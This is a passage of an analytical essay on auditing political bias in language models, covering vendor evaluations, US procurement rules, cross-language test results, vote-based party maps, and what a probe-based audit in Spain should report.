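OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions in American English. The questions cover 100 topics, drawn from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. Another model grades the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote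 to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

OpenAI reports that the main forms of bias are consistent across regions in early results, and suggests that its framework generalises globally. It gives no figures for any other region. The suggestion is plausible for some of the faults, since a chatbot that announces its own opinion on abortion does much the same thing in Poland as in the United States. It is less plausible for one-sided coverage, because a grader has to know which views count as serious positions in each country. Finding the same five faults everywhere would at most support measurement equivalence at the configural level. It wouldn't show that a score of 0.1 means the same amount of bias in India as in the United States.

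Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing political perspectives, for example about Democratic and Republican health care policies, and a grader model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful and thorough. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The evaluation focused on current US debate and did not assess international contexts. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

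Comparing the two answers in a pair has an advantage over a probe because it needs no zero point, but someone still has to choose the two sides. Two American parties make one pair per topic, while ten Spanish parties make 45, and the auditor has to decide which of those matter. A model could help Spain's Socialists and conservatives equally well but give worse help to anyone arguing for Catalan independence.

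### What governments ask for

American rules on federal purchases come closest to a legal standard of neutrality. An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), who directs the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. He repeats its description of neutral models as "nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas", but gives no scale, threshold or definition of the centre. He mentions tests with paired political prompts as one kind of evidence an agency may request, and adds that agencies will sometimes need benchmarks in several languages.

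In the memo, Vought also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. A probe needs activations, which an outside auditor can't compute for a closed model without the weights or the developer's help. For most commercial models, then, an agency would have to rely on the vendor's own probe score.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has since loosened the duty on contractors. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), a June draft of its contract clause required models to be neutral and nonpartisan. The final version, which takes effect on 19 October 2026, calls instead for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government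 may still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors must also give notice within seven days of any change that materially increases bias in a model's output.

Critics object that nobody has defined what these tests should look for. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation points out that people will disagree about what counts as ideological content. In a joint response to an earlier draft, the privacy group EPIC and its partners warned that undefined standards would let an administration judge models by benchmarks it chose. A probe would supply a precise number, but it wouldn't answer that objection, because whoever chose the labels and the zero point would have decided what neutral means.

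The European Union's AI Act doesn't provide a standard either, because it places no general duty of political neutrality on chatbots. It does class systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, and providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination.

### The same models in three languages

An audit in English may not even rank models correctly for users who write in another language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French. Each model took the official version in each language four times, answering every statement in a separate conversation. The table shows the economic scores, where lower means further left.

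| | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

All five models are on the economic left in every language, so a verdict of left or right wouldn't change, but the order of the models does. Of the ten pairs of models, four swap order on the economic axis between English and Spanish, and four between English and French. On the social axis, four pairs swap between English and Spanish, and five between English and French. A buyer who wanted the model closest to zero on economics would choose Mistral Large from the English scores and GPT-3.5 from the Spanish or French ones.

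Some of these reversals mean little because the scores are so close. On the social axis, GPT-4o and Mistral Large are only 0.06 points apart in English, and all the models except GPT-3.5 are within about 0.3 points of each other in Spanish. The economic result for Mistral Large is more substantial, because the model goes from the least left-wing of the five in English to the most left-wing in Spanish.

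The test language also affects what an auditor would conclude about a new model version. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, the economic score changed by less than 0.1 points in English and by 6.6 points in French. A contractor who monitored only English would have found no material change to report.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues then checked whether the official translations had caused the differences between languages. They retranslated the English statements into Spanish and French with DeepL, a translation program. Of the 13 differences that had held up when they resampled the questions, 12 held up with the new translations. Rewording the statements in all three languages changed the results more. GPT-3.5's rightward economic shift in Spanish disappeared, going from +2.13 to −0.03, while the other four models now shifted left. On a different political questionnaire, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral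 Large shifted left in Spanish, and GPT-3.5 again showed no rightward shift.

The differences between languages persist, but their size and sometimes their direction depend on the wording. In these results, an auditor could not correct an English audit by adding a fixed amount for Spanish, and would need a new estimate for each model and each questionnaire. A fixed correction would otherwise be attractive, because Debevc and colleagues found that languages mostly shift a model's positions without reordering its personas.

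Assigning a model a political identity can also change how its answers differ between languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the test with five Argentine identities, including a Peronist and a supporter of the former president Mauricio Macri. Qwen-2.5 showed no clear difference between languages without an identity, but it did under four of the five. An earlier version of the study, *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), averaged over those identities and a neutral condition. It placed GPT-4o to the right of GPT-3.5 on economics in English but to the left of it in Spanish.

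None of this work tested probes, and Weeber and colleagues found almost no differences between languages when they used other statements and models. But a probe reads the activations of the same kind of model, so an auditor has no reason to assume that a reading that is neutral in English will be neutral in Spanish.

### Parliamentary votes as a local yardstick

An alternative is to compare a model with the parties of the country where people use it. *Llama meets EU* (Chalkidis and Brandl, 2024), an early attempt, used 22 statements from a questionnaire for European voters. The questionnaire's seven themes include European integration, which has no American counterpart. The model, a version of Llama 2, refused to give an opinion on any of the statements until Chalkidis and Brandl changed its instructions. Refusals like these are the best argument for probes, which can take a reading when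 a model declines to answer. But a user who gets only refusals isn't exposed to any slant the probe finds, unless it appears in other tasks.

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, used real votes instead of questionnaires. They collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, along with each party's vote. They asked the models to vote on the motions, showing them only the proposed action and not the arguments for it. Most of the models, such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, were small and are now several generations old.

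To put models and parties on one map, they fitted a regression that predicts a party's Chapel Hill scores on the economic left–right and GAL–TAN scales from its votes. When they left out one party at a time, the votes explained 81% to 97% of the variation in the scores. They then applied the regression to the models' votes. In all three countries, the models were close together on the centre-left or in the centre. In Spain they were closest to the Socialists (PSOE) and two Catalan nationalist parties, the left-wing ERC and the centrist Junts, and far from the conservative PP and the far-right VOX.

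This yardstick has clear advantages over the Political Compass. It covers thousands of proposals that legislators actually had to decide on, and nobody picked them to fit a theory of two axes. But the map may mislead when a model votes in a way that no party would. In simplified form, the formula for each axis is

score = a + Σⱼ bⱼvⱼ

where vⱼ is the vote on motion j (+1 for, −1 against, 0 for an abstention) and bⱼ is its weight. Imagine models that ignore the content of the motions and differ only in how readily they vote in favour. If a model's average vote is m on every kind of motion, its expected position is

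left–right = a₁ + mB₁ and GAL–TAN = a₂ + mB₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the sums of the weights on each axis. As m changes, these points trace a straight line across the map. In the Spanish data, the models do form a strikingly straight diagonal line. Real political differences could produce one too, but so could a tendency to say yes. Giving the models each motion again with its proposal reversed would help tell these apart, because a model that responds to content should change its vote.

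A score near the middle is ambiguous for a similar reason, since it could come from moderate views or from votes that follow no party's pattern. In the Netherlands, the models scored about 5 to 6 on GAL–TAN, close to moderate Christian parties and far from the progressive ones. Chen and colleagues nevertheless summarise the models' social values as liberal and progressive across the three countries.

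Votes also reflect tactics. The Spanish data run from 2016 to 2025, and the Socialists governed for most of that time, often with support from ERC and later from Junts. A model inclined to approve proposals may end up near the parties that passed most of the legislation, whatever their ideology.

### Spain, premise by premise

Spain is a favourable case for a probe trained on US categories, because its main parties compete along a recognisable left–right axis and language models are trained on a lot of Spanish text.

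A probe trained on English text plausibly works in Spanish too. Political training in English shifted models' opinions in Spanish by a similar amount, and value directions found in English also worked in Spanish. Nobody has published a test of the congressional probe on Spanish political texts, though it would take little work. But people in Spain also write to chatbots in Catalan, Galician and Basque, and results for Spanish may not hold in those languages. The ParlaMint collection includes debates from the Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque parliaments, so an auditor could test the probe in each language separately.

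An American probe would probably place VOX to the right of PP and PP to the right of PSOE, but the zero point is harder to set. The Spanish centre could be the midpoint between the two largest parties, the average of all parties weighted by seats, or the average position that voters give themselves. These can differ, and a probe trained on Congress uses none of them, so the auditor has to pick one and find texts that represent it.

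The third premise fails because one of the deepest conflicts in Spanish politics, over the unity of the state, cuts across left and right. ERC and Junts disagree about economics but both want Catalan independence, which PSOE, PP and VOX all oppose. The US Congress has no comparable division, and the nearest equivalent may be the argument over states' rights. American conservatives invoke states' rights more often, so the probe might score a left-wing case for Catalan self-government as conservative. It could also give a score of zero to a model that always defended Spanish unity, or to one that always attacked it.

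The vote-based map has the same gap. It places the models nearest to PSOE, ERC and Junts, although PSOE opposes independence and ERC and Junts support it. The votes contain information about this conflict, but a map with only an economic and a GAL–TAN axis cannot show it. The Chapel Hill experts also rate parties on regional decentralisation, so Chen and colleagues' method could include a third axis.

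No one has tested whether the political direction a probe reads also affects the model's answers in Spanish. The published experiment with unaligned English political vectors left out Spanish. *Bias Beyond Borders* includes Spanish, but doesn't show that a left–right direction controls the answers.

An auditor with good results on the first two premises could still make a narrower claim, such as that on economic and social issues Spain shares with the United States, the model's readings in Spanish fall between those for PSOE and PP texts. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show that the model is neutral for Spanish users.

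### One common axis or many local ones

A common axis has serious arguments in its favour, even though Spain's territorial conflict seems to require local ones. A company that sells one model in 50 countries needs to see whether the model treats them differently, which it can't do with 50 unrelated scales. A common axis also makes it harder for an auditor to choose whichever local measure gives a convenient result. And many countries have no expert survey or easily usable record of votes from which to build a local scale.

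The case for local axes is that the audited claim is about particular users. If those users disagree mainly about caste, language or the constitution, they can't tell from a score on taxes and abortion whether the model takes sides on those issues. Local axes also let the auditor define the centre relative to the people who will use the model.

Probes trained on US categories can't rank countries together by bias, because the ranking depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a model is half a point right of centre on a ten-point economic scale in two countries. The main parties are one point apart in the first country and five points apart in the second. The bias is equal in points, but as a share of the distance between the parties it is 50% in the first country and 10% in the second. Points suit questions about the model's policy positions, while the share suits questions about how partisan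 the model will seem to local users.

Chen and colleagues try to combine the two approaches by projecting local votes onto Chapel Hill axes. This works only as well as the axes apply across countries, and the evidence that they do is limited to economic policy in Europe. The models also appear slightly further right in Spain than in Norway, but this could be because they voted on different motions in each country or because the formulas were fitted separately.

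Auditors should judge a model's neutrality in one country on that country's local axes, because a common axis can give the wrong answer however precisely they measure it. A common axis is better for tracking one model across versions, or for comparing how it treats several countries on an issue they share. Auditors can report both results, as long as nobody averages them into one number.

### What to report with a probe score

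A reader needs at least five pieces of information to judge what a probe score means outside the probe's training setting.

| | What the auditor should report |
|---|---|
| Language | The language of the training texts and of the texts under audit, with separate results for each language |
| Label source | Whose politics the labels describe, who produced them and when |
| Local validation | How well the probe orders local parties or texts, how many parties the test included, and which major local issues it can't detect |
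| Zero point | Which local position zero stands for, and how far from zero still counts as neutral |
| Intervention test | How answers in that language change when the auditor shifts activations along the probe's direction, compared with a random shift of the same size |

With ten parties, as in the Spanish voting data, a Spearman correlation below about 0.65 isn't significant at the 5% level.

The auditor should also fix the neutral range in advance, because a small sample can make almost any model look neutral. Suppose the readings average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the auditor accepts any average between −0.2 and +0.2. With 25 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3. It includes zero but extends beyond the neutral range, so the result doesn't show that the model is neutral. With 400 answers, the interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.15. The average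 now differs significantly from zero, but the result supports the conclusion that the model is neutral because the whole interval lies within the range.
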